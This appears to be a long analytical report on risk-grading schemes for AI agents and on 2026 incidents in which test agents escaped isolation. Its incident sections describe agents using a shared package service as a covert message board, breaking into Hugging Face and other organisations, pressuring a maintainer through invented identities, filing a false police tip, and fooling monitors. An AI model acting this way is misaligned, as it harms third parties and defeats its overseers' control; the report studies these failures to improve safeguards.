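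To find an agent's level, a tester first runs it alone on a set of tasks. If it reaches a chosen success rate, it counts as Level 5. If not, the tester offers approvals, then advice, then closer collaboration, until the agent succeeds. This mostly measures how much help the agent needs, which can differ from how much control the user has. An agent that often fails alone could get a low level even if nothing in its design makes it wait for help before deleting a file.

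A level also describes how an agent should work, but the agent may not always work that way. Feng and colleagues class OpenAI's Operator as Level 2, though it once bought a dozen eggs without asking.

Tests that record only whether a model completes a task alone can misjudge risk. Suppose one agent can earn money unaided and another can do so only after a user clicks "approve". Such a test would rate the second agent as safer, although the risks are similar if users approve readily.

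There is no agreed scale of autonomy. The Cloud Security Alliance's *Levels of Autonomy* proposes six levels, modelled on the scale for self-driving cars. *Defining AI Agents* (2026) compares several scales. On one, Level 3 means that a person and an AI system collaborate as equals, whereas on Feng and colleagues' scale it means that the agent leads and the user advises. A contract that allows agents "up to Level 3" is therefore ambiguous unless it names the scale.

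### Singapore's framework

Singapore's technology and media regulator, the Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), treats autonomy as one factor among many. Under IMDA's *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), the organisation that deploys an agent assesses how bad a failure would be and how likely it is. A failure is worse if the agent handles sensitive data, can change records, or takes actions that are hard to reverse. It is more likely if the agent plans its own work, does complex tasks, reads outside material, or interacts with other agents.

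IMDA sets no official tiers, so no score triggers a fixed list of controls. It recommends human approval for high-stakes, irreversible or unusual actions, and it prefers limits enforced by software over instructions in a prompt. Companies have added their own tiers to this advice.

Dayos, an automation company, uses an agent to handle its internal IT requests. The company scored each type of request on how bad a mistake would be, whether someone could undo it, and whether a person could realistically review each step. About 60% of requests, including password resets, fell into the lowest tier. The agent completes these without an engineer, and a reviewer later audits a sample. Another 30%, such as fixes for failed connections between systems, need an engineer's approval. The agent may not handle the remaining 10%, which include security changes and updates to live systems.

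The lowest tier looks too lenient for password resets. Dayos counts them as low in severity and fully reversible, which is true of an honest mistake. But if the agent resets a password for an impostor, a second reset won't recover what the impostor has already copied. The agent asks the requester to confirm the action, but this doesn't stop an impostor, who will confirm it.

The drug company MSD grades whole agents instead, on five levels of agency. Agents at low levels get a quick review, those in the middle get an impact assessment, and those at higher levels get a review of the company's systems and, where appropriate, testing. MSD is also building software to enforce policy on running agents, and the highest levels can't be enabled until that software is in place. Grading types of action, as Dayos does, works better for an agent with mixed duties. If one agent answers status enquiries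 and also changes permissions, a single grade will be too strict for the enquiries or too loose for the permission changes.

### Berkeley's checkpoints

The University of California, Berkeley's Center for Long-Term Cybersecurity published a risk-management profile for AI agents in February 2026. PPC Land's *UC Berkeley unveils framework as AI agents threaten to outrun oversight* (2026) reports that the profile describes model-centred approaches as inadequate for agents. The profile recommends that organisations define autonomy levels from L0 to L5, assign permissions by role and apply least privilege.

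Stanford Law School's *Kill Switches Don’t Work If the Agent Writes the Policy* (2026) proposes thresholds that apply while an agent is working. A person would review the agent after a set time without supervision, after a set number of calls to other services, or when it requests something outside its scope. Crossing certain thresholds would shut the agent down automatically.

The Stanford article objects that an agent may have made its important decisions before it reaches a checkpoint. Its author promotes a rival set of 48 controls, but the objection is sound when the threshold is a count. If a review comes after every 100 tool calls, the agent can still delete a database on its third call. The article also argues that agents don't work in separate steps that a checkpoint could interrupt. This is less convincing, because the harness runs each tool call and can hold any of them. Counting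 calls or hours helps against harm that builds up slowly, such as overspending. To prevent sudden harm, the operator has to specify the dangerous action and stop it before it runs.

### Thresholds on measured behaviour

An operator could also test how often an agent misbehaves and relax the controls as the results improve. Dehghantanha recommends keeping highly sensitive actions under human approval until measures such as the unsafe action rate meet a target. This rate is the share of test scenarios in which the agent breaks policy:

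unsafe action rate = scenarios with a violation / all scenarios

Counting violations by scenario can give a very different result from counting them by action. Suppose an agent takes 50 actions in each of 100 scenarios and breaks a rule once in each of ten scenarios. Its unsafe action rate, counted by scenario, is 10%, but 99.8% of its actions complied with policy. An operator who lifted the approval requirement once 99% of actions complied would lift it for this agent, even though it breaks a rule in one scenario out of ten.

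Dehghantanha gives no figure for the target. A sensible figure would depend on the action, since a 1% rate might be tolerable for misfiled documents but not for large payments. For updates, though, the survey gives an example of a limit, rejecting a new version if the unsafe action rate rises by more than two percentage points for any type of attack.

That limit is hard to apply to small tests because their results vary by chance. The survey suggests, again as an example, 100 trials for each type of attack. With that many trials, if the true rate is 5% for both the old and the new version, the measured rate will still rise by more than two points about one time in five. Small increases can also accumulate. Unless the operator also compares each version with the original, five updates that each add 1.5 points would all pass, for a total increase of 7.5 points.

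GovTech, a Singapore government agency, widened access in stages without setting a numerical target. It first gave coding agents only to its own staff, for lower-risk systems, and barred connections to outside tool servers. During that phase, it built central logging and tested a way to connect to approved servers. It is now extending access to other agencies, with contractors to follow. Expanding in stages limits the damage from early mistakes, but IMDA's account doesn't include a failure rate that would have stopped the expansion.

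### From a list of capabilities to safeguards

*AGENTSAFE* (Khan, Joyce and Habiba, 2025) starts with a list of everything a particular agent can do. The organisation then builds a risk register by linking each capability to a risk from the MIT AI Risk Repository, a catalogue of more than 1,600 risks, and describing how the harm could happen. For a hospital's diagnostic agent, one entry links access to patient records with the risk of leaking identifiable details in a summary.

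The next step adds safeguards. Each tool gets a sandbox with its own access rules, and software checks each tool call against a policy for each category of risk before the call runs. Actions that the register marks as high-impact go to a person. The hospital's agent can therefore read records but not change them, and a clinician must approve any recommendation to change a patient's treatment.

A register makes it easy to trace a safeguard to the risk it addresses and to spot a capability that has no safeguard. But the hospital example has no column for severity or likelihood, so someone still has to judge which risks need a person's approval.

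Khan and colleagues also suggest targets for stopping an agent. In the hospital, for example, the system might have to halt unauthorised access to records within 200 milliseconds at least 99.9% of the time. The 50 to 100 scenarios in their validation plan are far too few to check this, because showing 99.9% reliability with 95% confidence would take about 3,000 independent trials without a failure.

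### One model in three deployments

Suppose a company runs three agents on the same model. A research assistant reads public websites and a library of reports, and works overnight without supervision. A coding agent edits a copy of a project in a sandbox with no network access. An operations agent has credentials for the live database and a monthly budget of $5,000 for cloud services. The model's capability ratings are the same for all three.

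The company can set each agent's controls by estimating how much damage the agent could do before anyone checks. If a single action can cause an irreversible loss of at most *d*, and the agent can take at most *k* actions between checks, then the irreversible loss between checks is at most *dk*. The agent's access largely determines *d*, though backups and delays reduce it, and its autonomy determines *k*.

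| | Research assistant | Coding agent | Operations agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Access | Reads the web and reports | Edits a copy of the code | Changes live data and spends money |
| Autonomy | Level 5: works alone | Level 4: a person approves the finished code | Level 4: a person approves some actions |
| Can the company undo mistakes? | Nothing to undo, unless data leaks | Yes, from a saved version | Often not |
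| Controls | Logs, a limit on computing costs, and no confidential reports | Sandbox, saved versions, and review before the code goes live | Narrow credentials, a spending cap, separate backups, delayed deletion, and approval for irreversible changes |

For the research assistant, *k* is very large but *d* is close to zero, so it can work all night. That changes if the library contains confidential reports, because a web request can carry their contents out. The company then has to remove those reports or restrict the assistant to approved sites, so even an agent that can only read may need strict controls.

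While editing, the coding agent can ruin at most the work since the last saved version, so approving each edit would add little protection. The company instead checks the code before it goes live, because faulty code could do far more damage after that point.

The operations agent needs different controls for different actions. If each purchase is capped at $200 and someone checks after every ten, the agent can waste at most $2,000 between checks. A single database deletion is a disaster, so even a check after every action would come too late. The company has to reduce *d* with a delay and backups that the agent can't reach, or require approval before the deletion.

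Terminal 3, a data-privacy company, controls its payroll agent in a similar way. Before each monthly run, the human resources director specifies which employee records the agent may use and the maximum total it may transfer. Secure hardware then blocks any action outside those limits.

In this example, the research assistant has the highest autonomy level and needs the fewest controls. *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026), which adopts Feng and colleagues' levels, states that higher autonomy demands more rigorous controls. That holds when two agents have the same access, but ranking these three by autonomy would be misleading.

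A deployment grade still has to take the model's capability ratings into account. If the model can break out of a sandbox, the coding agent could do much more harm than ruining a copy of a project, and the company would need stronger isolation.

### Can a grade stay accurate?

An agent's permissions may change during a task. Microsoft's repair agent, for example, can borrow a user's credentials when its own are insufficient, so a grade based on an agent's initial access could be wrong minutes later.

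IMDA recommends reviewing an agent again after certain changes, with a light review for small prompt edits and a full one for a new model or more autonomy. But a committee can't meet every time an agent gains access mid-task. The harness could require approval for deletions as soon as the agent receives a credential for a live system. Dehghantanha similarly proposes that the system automatically pause the agent's tools or switch the agent to dry runs when it behaves suspiciously.

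Connecting two agents can create a danger that neither had alone. Dehghantanha defines privilege-escalation distance as the number of steps on the shortest path from untrusted input to a privileged action. If the operations agent reads only material written by staff, no path leads from a stranger's web page to the live database. But if the company starts sending the research assistant's reports to the operations agent, an instruction planted on the web page can pass through a report to the agent with the credentials. Neither agent has gained a permission, so the company would notice the new path only if it graded the two agents together.

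The distance is a rough measure, because by default it counts a step through a strict filter the same as an open one. As a simpler precaution, MSD by default confines agents built into outside vendors' products to those products.

Users can also loosen the controls after an assessment. Tencent's coding agent, CodeBuddy, can read files without asking, but by default it asks before editing them or running commands. Users and organisations can choose more permissive settings for each project, though CodeBuddy may still ask about a command that looks suspicious, even if the user has already allowed that type. Claude Code users often bypass permission checks, so a grade based on the product's default settings would be wrong for many of them. A safer rule would let users add restrictions freely but require a new assessment before they remove any.

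The people who assign a grade may benefit from a low one. If a company reviews low-level agents quickly, a project team has a reason to describe its agent as low-level. Dayos graded its own IT requests while selling the platform that handles them, so it had an interest in finding that most could run without an engineer.

A company acting in good faith may still focus on one danger and overlook another. Stability Solutions, which builds data infrastructure, judged its first customer-facing agent riskier than its 26 internal ones because outsiders could manipulate it. That is reasonable for prompt injection, but an ordinary mistake by an internal agent could do more damage because the internal agents have much broader access and can act on it.

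The outside certifiers that Feng and colleagues propose would reduce this conflict of interest, although a company that sells certificates also wants to keep its customers. Grades would be harder to manipulate if they depended on facts that someone else could check, such as whether an agent holds a credential for a live database, rather than on opinions such as "moderate severity".

### Do the grades predict harm?

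None of these schemes comes with evidence that agents with higher grades cause more harm. Feng and colleagues offer only a proposal, and Khan and colleagues describe how they would validate theirs. Some of IMDA's case studies report savings in time or licence fees, but none compares accident rates between tiers. *AURA* (Satta Chiris and Mishra, 2025) proposes a numerical score, which would look more exact but would need the same evidence.

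Experiments do support some of the factors behind the grades. Qu and colleagues found that the harness strongly affects how often a model oversteps, and Kaya and colleagues found that automatic snapshots prevented permanent losses. These results make it plausible that a grade based on autonomy and reversibility would predict some kinds of damage, but they don't show how to combine the factors or where to set the boundaries between tiers.

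Testing a whole scheme is difficult because an agent's grade determines its controls, which affect how many accidents it causes. Suppose that, without controls, high-grade agents would cause ten accidents per 1,000 tasks and low-grade agents would cause one. If strict controls on the high-grade agents prevent 90% of their accidents, both groups will have one accident per 1,000 tasks. The grades will then appear unrelated to risk, even though the strict controls were applied to the agents that needed them. Researchers could avoid this by also counting the harmful actions that the controls blocked.

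Grading the agents involved in past accidents is an easier way to check a scheme, though hindsight makes any scheme look better. An honest assessor would probably have given SaaStr's agent a high grade, because it could write to a database of live records. An assessor should also have noticed that the agent that deleted the DataTalks.Club database could destroy cloud services. PocketOS is a harder case, because its agent found the powerful token by chance. An assessor who relied on the company's list of the agent's permissions would probably have given it a low grade. Searching the files the agent could read might have turned up the token, but the assessor would also have had to discover that the token allowed far more than changing web domains.

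## What have agents that broke into outside systems shown about the controls?

Anyone who grades an agent by its access has to know what it can reach, and in 2026 even the largest developers sometimes got this wrong. During tests of hacking ability, models from OpenAI and Anthropic entered the systems of organisations that had no part in the tests. In most of these cases, the developer believed its agents were cut off from the internet.

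The tests were capture-the-flag exercises, in which an agent has to break into a practice target and retrieve a hidden piece of data called the flag. Testers had switched off some of the safeguards that customers' agents have, to measure what the models could do without them.

### OpenAI's models and Hugging Face

OpenAI was running ExploitGym, a set of 898 exercises in which an agent must find and exploit a software flaw. OpenAI intended the agents to work separately in sandboxes with no internet access. They could reach one shared service, which OpenAI hosted so they could install software packages. The service could download from the internet, and the agents found previously unknown flaws in it that let them use it as a relay. They also left notes for each other on the service.

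Agents that were stuck on their exercises searched online for the answers. Between 11 and 13 July, they broke into Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models and datasets. They ran code on dozens of its servers, obtained production credentials and some internal data, and downloaded four private code repositories. They also gained administrator access to one of OpenAI's own research clusters. OpenAI found no effect on its customers' data.

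OpenAI had several warnings. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), in late May an internal team saw agents leaving messages and reaching the internet. On 27 June, a security tool raised an alert, and responders traced it to an ExploitGym run that was using the package service as a message board. According to OpenAI's technical report, the on-call staff advised that the run did not have to stop. A week later, the agents' activity crashed the service. OpenAI rebuilt it and resumed testing on 7 July, but the people leading the response had not understood that the agents were communicating, and the agents were back online the next day.

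Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on 16 July without knowing who was behind it. OpenAI received an alert about unusual activity on 19 July, eight days after the break-in began, and connected it to Hugging Face the next day. On 27 June, two weeks before the break-in, the alert had worked but staff let the run continue, so faster detection would not have helped then.

OpenAI already had monitors that read agents' reasoning, but it didn't run them on these tests. It estimates that its current monitor would have paged the security team more than a day before the break-in. That estimate is probably optimistic, because OpenAI improved the monitor using what it learned from the incident.

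Impossible tasks seem to have contributed to the break-ins. No OpenAI model had ever solved 198 of the 898 exercises, and those 198 made up 93% of the exercises that agents discussed on the message board. Some agents already had the right flag but kept attacking Hugging Face for days, because they wrongly believed the grading software would also check how they had found it.

The agents' own judgement did not reliably stop them from breaking into outside systems. Some refused to take part, and one wrote that breaking into Hugging Face was "clearly unethical". Another hesitated until a different agent posted "GO" on the message board, and it treated that post as authorisation. When many agents share what they find, refusals by some offer little protection if others carry on.

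### Anthropic's four cases

OpenAI's disclosure on 21 July led Anthropic to check its own tests. Anthropic reported three incidents on 30 July in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) and disclosed a fourth in September. All four happened in test environments built by an outside partner, Irregular. Claude was told in its prompts that it had no internet access, but a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular had left the connection open.

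- **Claude Opus 4.7** attacked a real company whose web domain matched the name of the fictional target. Over four runs, it took credentials, reached a database with several hundred rows of live data, and deleted records.
- **Claude Mythos 5** uploaded a malicious package to the public registry for Python software. The package was available for about an hour and ran on 15 real systems. Claude used credentials from one of them to enter a security company's database.
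- **An internal research model** scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application. It stopped when it concluded that the target was real.
- **An early version of Claude Opus 4.6** gained administrator access to an outside system in January, changed settings and read personal information, according to SecurityWeek's *Widened Scan Turns Up Fourth Rogue Claude Cyber Incident* (2026). It had tried to abandon the exercise when it couldn't reach its target, but had no way to do so.

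Each run involved between 10 and 34 hours of active work, which would have given a live monitor plenty of time to intervene. But Anthropic did not find the first three cases until 24 July, about three months after the earliest of them, and began telling the victims on 27 July. The two organisations it could reach at first had not noticed anything.

### From 141,000 runs to 481 million transcripts

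Anthropic's first search covered 141,006 test runs in which it believed Claude could have reached the internet. To disclose quickly, it relied on an AI agent for the search, which missed a set of transcripts from other runs with internet access. Anthropic noticed them in August while gathering material for METR, an independent evaluation organisation it had asked to investigate. They included the January case, which had gone unnoticed for about seven months.

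Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts, including training runs and many tests unrelated to hacking. A first scan flagged 9.2 million transcripts, or about 2%, for signs of internet access such as web addresses, and Claude reviewed those. Anthropic reports that this search found the same four cases and no others as severe.

Finding all four known cases is reassuring, but it is a small test of the search method. A method that caught each such case only half the time would still find all four about 6% of the time (0.5⁴). Anthropic also already knew what these cases looked like, and unfamiliar misbehaviour might be harder to find.

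### The UK tests

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, gave its agents internet access to measure what they could do under the conditions a human attacker would have. AISI's *Incident Report* describes 122 runs, across seven models, in which an agent had to solve a hacking challenge on a simulated network. In 10 of the runs, agents took a total of 19 actions against real people or organisations. Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two.

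In the most serious case, an agent tried to add malicious code to a public software project. It invented several identities and used them to pressure the project's maintainer, who refused to accept the code. AISI has found no real-world harm from such attempts, but it says some nearly succeeded and that people's vigilance, not a technical barrier, stopped them.

The activity began on 25 July. On 28 July, AISI's general security monitoring flagged unusual data leaving a test system, and staff ended all the runs within about an hour. In some runs, a faulty prompt had led the agent to believe it could not solve the challenge without going out of bounds. But agents also misbehaved in runs where they had the instructions they needed, so the faulty prompts explain only some of the misbehaviour.

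AISI writes that its own case and the incidents at OpenAI and Anthropic point to a change in where the risk lies. Harm may come from capable agents that exceed their authority inside a research setting, as well as from people who misuse public models.

### Which controls failed

| | Isolation | Network settings | Monitoring | The model's own judgement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI and Hugging Face | Failed; agents exploited flaws in a shared service | Blocked direct access, but the shared service could reach the internet | Reasoning monitors were off; staff let a run continue after an alert | Failed in many agents; some refused |
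| Anthropic's four cases | Not tested; the way out was open | Failed; internet access left on by mistake | Mostly reviews of samples afterwards | Failed; one model stopped, but only after breaking in |
| UK tests | Held; agents did not enter AISI's other systems | Internet access left on deliberately | No monitor built for the test; general monitoring took about three days | Failed in 10 of 122 runs |

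A second barrier is most useful when the first fails unexpectedly, but people who trust the first barrier have little reason to add another. Suppose that the network settings are wrong in 1% of test environments, and that a live monitor would miss 10% of break-ins. If the two fail independently, an agent that tries to break out will succeed unnoticed in 0.1% of environments. If the developer leaves out the monitor because it believes the network is closed, the figure is 1%. (These numbers are invented.)

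Anthropic's mistaken belief weakened more than one barrier, because it also led the company to tell Claude that there was no internet. This gave the model a reason to treat real systems as part of the exercise. AISI did not make this mistake, but it relied on the models to stay within bounds. It says that doing so had seemed an acceptable risk with earlier models and that it did not reconsider soon enough.

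Kok Tin Gan, who runs the security company NyxLab, told PBS that safety is increasingly about what authority agents have and which actions need approval. That is good advice for a customer's email agent, but it covers less of the OpenAI incident, because OpenAI's agents found other people's credentials on the public internet. A list of the access the developer had granted would not have included those credentials.

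These cases are a poor guide to how often customers' agents misbehave. In AISI's tests, 8% of runs included an unsanctioned action, as did 21% of Mythos 5's 43 runs. In Anthropic's first search, six of 141,006 runs (about 0.004%) involved a break-in. The rates differ so much partly because AISI gave every agent internet access and a hard challenge, while Anthropic counted every run in which access might have been possible.

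Customers' agents also have protections that these agents lacked. In a test built after the incident, OpenAI found that ChatGPT's instructions and harness could cut a model's tendency to attack infrastructure more than 100-fold. Anthropic found that the classifiers on Claude Fable 5 would have blocked its first three cases, and Claude Code's auto mode two of them. Both companies stand to benefit from these findings, but ordinary safeguards would plausibly have prevented much of the harm.

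### A false tip to the police

On 9 October, Anthropic disclosed a further group of cases, which it considered much less severe. Some came from employees' ordinary use of Claude, so such behaviour is not confined to tests, as Southern (2026), in *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests*, also reported. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) sorts the cases into four groups:

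- running commands on a server through a basic software flaw
- submitting sensitive forms on real websites
- getting around a restriction to reach data that required a token or a fee
- using link-shortening services to avoid limits in Claude's own web tool

In one case, Anthropic asked Claude Haiku 4.5, a model it sells to businesses, to invent and carry out tasks on randomly chosen web pages. On 18 July, the model reached a Philadelphia police page about an unsolved murder. It filled in the tip form, claiming to have seen someone "matching the description" nearby, although the page contained no description.

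Anthropic found the tip in its logs on 28 September, according to Novaknown's *Claude Was Told Not to Submit Anything Destructive* (2026). It had gone unnoticed for 72 days. The police learned of it only when Anthropic told them on 7 October, according to Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026). They then found it in the website's records, marked as spam and never forwarded. The police called the delay "unacceptable".

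The model needed no hacking ability to do this, and its internet access was intentional. Anthropic had told it not to log in, create accounts, enter personal data, buy anything or submit anything destructive. But Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026) quotes the company as saying that the instructions "did not rule out form submissions". The model therefore had to judge whether a false tip was destructive. A harness that blocked every form submission would have stopped the tip without relying on the model's judgement.

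### Why Anthropic changed its view

In July, Anthropic considered its first three cases closer to "a harness and operational failure than a model alignment failure". It had told Claude in the prompts that there was no internet access, and hacking exercises often contain realistic details, so Claude might reasonably have mistaken real systems for simulated ones. Anthropic was also encouraged that its newest model had stopped once it recognised its target as real.

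By 31 August, the company blamed both its operational security and the models' alignment. The alignment problems it identified were biased reasoning, in which a model interprets evidence in whatever way lets it continue, and recklessness, a willingness to do harm in order to finish a narrow task.

Some of the evidence came from rerunning the models from chosen points in the original transcripts and changing what they saw. When the changes made it clearer to Mythos 5 that it was on the real internet, it admitted more often that it might do harm but mostly carried on, and only unambiguous evidence made it stop. Fresh copies of the model, shown single results without the earlier conversation, were also much more likely to recognise that the systems were real.

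The same method weakened the encouraging result from July. The internal research model continued the attack in most reruns, so it may originally have stopped by chance. Claude Opus 4.7 correctly identified the company as real but treated the attack as allowed by the exercise. It attacked much less often when the researchers added clues that nobody had authorised the attack.

Anthropic's later view is better supported, because the July account relied heavily on what the models had written about their beliefs. The company now says it should not have drawn such strong conclusions from those statements. Poor judgement led the models to use the open connection, but the false prompt still mattered, and Anthropic believes none of the four cases would have happened if the environments had been offline as intended.

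Biased reasoning can also mislead a monitor. Anthropic tested new monitors that read a model's reasoning after it has acted. They missed the Mythos 5 case because the model's reasoning led them to treat the environment as simulated. The company's new live monitors, which can block an action before it runs, reliably caught the behaviour.

In a simulated exercise that could not be solved within its rules, the newer models Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1 still took a severely harmful action about 30% of the time, compared with about 80% for Mythos 5. The 30% figure is hard to interpret because the newer models took these actions only after stating that the environment was simulated, which was true in this case.

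Anthropic suspects that flawed training contributed to what Mythos 5 did, but it found no single root cause. It deliberately trained a model on 80 exercises in which cheating was possible, and in simulations that model broke out of its sandbox and attacked other systems. This shows that rewarding cheating can produce such behaviour, although Anthropic's released models did not misbehave to the same degree in those simulations.

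### What the organisations changed

OpenAI removed the shared package service from the research environment involved and required agents there to run in virtual machines. It also put two independent layers of network controls around high-risk work and now also monitors models' reasoning during tests. To avoid another decision like the one on 27 June, it is writing rules on when staff must escalate a warning, who can stop a run and who can approve restarting it. It is also training models to report that a task is broken and to distrust instructions from agents with no authority to give them.

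Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) acknowledges that the company had largely relied on a single layer of defence, the configuration of the test environment. It paused its hacking tests and built a classifier that watches for attempts to escape or unexpected internet access. The classifier blocks the action, ends the task and alerts a person. Anthropic also asked outside organisations that test its unreleased models with reduced safeguards to follow a set of practices:

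- Keep the environment offline by default, and verify this before every evaluation.
- Have the model try to escape under close supervision before the real test.
- Confirm that the challenge has a solution.
- Tell the model which targets and actions are allowed.
- Run a live monitor that knows these limits and can end the test.

Anthropic also recommends writing limits as instructions rather than descriptions. If someone has misconfigured the network, "You should not access the internet" still applies, but "You do not have internet access" becomes false and may lead the model to treat the systems it finds as fake. After the false police tip, Anthropic turned off live internet access for all its internal evaluations until it can confirm that its monitoring reliably catches such behaviour.

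AISI no longer grants internet access by default in its hacking tests and now requires a reason for it, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). AISI is also adding live monitoring and checking that its challenges can be solved as intended. Under tighter limits, a model may score too low because it can't download the tools a real attacker would use. Developers could then underestimate what it can do and apply weaker safeguards than it needs. AISI hopes to avoid this with finer network controls that allow only some connections.

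## Who has to apply the controls, and who checks them?

OpenAI trained the models that broke into Hugging Face, and it also ran the tests and managed the servers, so it could correct most of the failures itself. A business that uses an agent rarely has that much control. One company may have trained the model, another may sell the harness, and a third may host the mailbox, while the business decides which passwords to give the agent.

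### Five parties with different controls

The Frontier Model Forum describes agent security as a responsibility shared among five parties. The table applies this division of responsibility to an agent that forwards invoices.

| Party | Its part, according to the Forum | In the invoice example |
|---|---|---|
| Model developer | Anticipate how people will deploy the model, and defend it against prompt injection and memory poisoning | Trains the model to ignore orders in a stranger's email |
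| Deployer, which serves the agent to users | Sandboxes, least privilege, monitoring and logs | Limits the agent to one mailbox and records what it sends |
| Tool or harness provider | Supply parts that others build into their agents | Offers a permission to send mail only to listed addresses |
| Third-party site | Detect, where possible, how much authority an agent has | The supplier's site checks whether the agent may change an order |
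| User | Choose what to use the agent for, and grant or revoke permissions | Keeps the agent out of personal mail |

This division follows what each party can change. PocketOS could have kept its token away from its coding agent, but only Railway could have offered a token limited to certain operations. The Forum therefore recommends addressing security guidance for each layer to whoever controls it.

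The brief is less helpful on who must act. It lists specific tasks for developers and deployers but defines tool providers without listing any for them, and a company that ignores the brief faces no penalty. The Forum's members are large developers, which have an interest in sharing the responsibility with others.

### How isolation fell between two parties

The agents that attacked Hugging Face got around their isolation from each other through Artifactory, a shared package service made by another company. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), agents could leave messages in the service's cache with only the permissions needed to install packages. METR understands that Artifactory isn't explicitly designed to stop its users from communicating through it.

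OpenAI was relying on sandboxes for isolation, and the maker of the shared tool had not designed it to isolate users. The maker could have offered a mode that hides each user's activity from the others, or OpenAI could have given each agent a separate copy of the tool. It makes more sense to hold OpenAI responsible here, as the deployer, because only OpenAI knew that these users had to be kept apart.

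The Forum raises a similar problem with the Model Context Protocol, an open standard for connecting agents to tools. The standard includes controls over which tools an agent may use, but they work only if the companies that adopt it implement them carefully.

### Laws on models and laws on deployed systems

The main laws on advanced AI put most duties on the company that trains the model and few on the company that gives an agent its passwords.

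| Law | What it covers | Main duties |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, general-purpose models | Models, with the strictest rules for those posing systemic risk | Test the model, reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents, keep the model secure |
| EU AI Act, high-risk systems | Deployed systems, classified by their use | Manage risks, keep logs, make human oversight possible |
| California's SB 53 | Frontier models | Publish a safety framework, report critical incidents, send the state summaries of risks from internal use |
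| New York's RAISE Act | Frontier models | Publish a safety framework, report incidents within 72 hours |
| Illinois's SB 315 | Frontier models | Publish a safety framework, hire an outside auditor every year |

The EU's rules for general-purpose models have applied since August 2025, and the European Commission gained the power to enforce them a year later. Developers can use a voluntary code of practice to show that they comply. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams et al., 2026) notes that developers who sign the code must have qualified independent evaluators test their models. The code allows exceptions, for example if a developer has searched for a qualified evaluator and found none.

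California's law, which took effect in January 2026, gives some legal force to the safety frameworks that developers used to publish voluntarily. The state can seek up to $1 million for a violation if a large developer doesn't follow its own framework, but the developer still writes the framework and can revise it. The provision most relevant to agents requires developers to send California's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from their internal use of their models, every three months or on another reasonable schedule.

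New York's law takes effect on 1 January 2027. Illinois goes further by requiring an annual audit, in which someone outside the company checks whether it complied. An auditor can discover that a company ignored its framework, but if the framework is vague, the auditor has little to check the company against.

All three state laws target catastrophes. California defines these as single incidents that cause more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage. None of the three laws would have required anyone to report what happened at PocketOS.

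The EU AI Act's high-risk rules cover deployed systems but have not yet taken effect. According to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (July 2026), an amendment postponed them to 2 December 2027 for uses listed in the Act, such as hiring, and to 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products.

Suppose an employer uses an agent to rank job applicants. From December 2027, the company that supplies the agent will have to design it to keep logs and to let a person oversee and stop it. The employer will have to assign competent people to oversee it, keep the logs for at least six months, and suspend the agent if it poses a serious risk. If the employer instead repurposes a general office agent to rank applicants, the employer can become the legal provider and take on the supplier's duties too.

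Most coding and email agents will fall outside these rules because the Act classifies systems by what people use them for. An ordinary coding agent doesn't become high-risk just because it holds an administrator's password. Contract, data protection and negligence law still apply to its mistakes, but mostly after the damage has been done.

### Proposed laws and technical standards

The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft in the US Congress, would place government evaluators inside AI companies and make developers liable for their models' unintended actions against third parties. According to Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (December 2026), the draft has one Republican backer, and most of its measures would take 18 months to start.

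Liability of this kind fits the Hugging Face case well, because an outside organisation suffered the harm and OpenAI controlled everything that led to it. It is harder to apply to PocketOS, which was a customer, not a third party, although the car-rental firms that lost their bookings arguably were third parties. Anthropic trained the model, Cursor supplied the harness, PocketOS stored the token, and Railway deleted the backups along with the database. If Anthropic alone had to pay, the other three would have less reason to fix their own parts.

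Technical standards could settle some of these questions in advance, for instance by specifying how a token should list the operations it permits. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) started an AI Agent Standards Initiative in February 2026 and has consulted companies on agent security and on how agents should identify themselves. NIST's standards are voluntary, but a customer can require them in a contract. NIST's general cybersecurity framework dates from 2014, and the Forum notes that it was not designed for today's agents, although it remains useful for securing the computers they run on.

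### What companies disclose about their agents

Customers who want to compare agents' safeguards will find little published information. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) covers 30 prominent agents, only four of which had their own system card. Developers had disclosed no internal safety test results for 25 of the agents, and there was no information on outside testing for 23.

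A system card for the underlying model can't fill this gap, because Qu and colleagues found that how often a model oversteps depends heavily on the harness. The Index, though, describes agents as they were at the end of 2025 and records only what companies publish, so some of the 25 may have tested their agents thoroughly without releasing the results.

Developers publish only scattered figures about the agents they use internally. Charnock and colleagues report that Anthropic runs only some of its internal agents in sandboxes and has not extensively evaluated the human-review stage of its monitoring. OpenAI reported that its monitoring left out less than 0.1% of traffic, but its reasoning monitors did not run on the tests that led to the Hugging Face break-in. A company that monitors 99.9% of a million tasks still leaves 1,000 unmonitored, and those could include the most dangerous ones.

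### METR's three weeks at Anthropic

Outside evaluators have usually tested a finished model remotely, shortly before its release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that such tests could not have caught the Hugging Face incident, which arose much earlier in development. These tests also can't establish whether a company's monitors cover all its agents. In an embedded assessment, independent evaluators work inside the company, usually in its offices, with employee-like access to systems, staff and documents.

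In the first one, in March 2026, METR researcher David Rein spent three weeks attacking part of the system that monitors and secures Anthropic's internal agents (METR, 2026). He found several new weaknesses. Some activity could escape the monitors, and simple methods reliably fooled them. Anthropic fixed one gap within a day of his finding it. METR concluded that none of the weaknesses severely undermined the main claims in Anthropic's sabotage risk report for Claude Opus 4.6.

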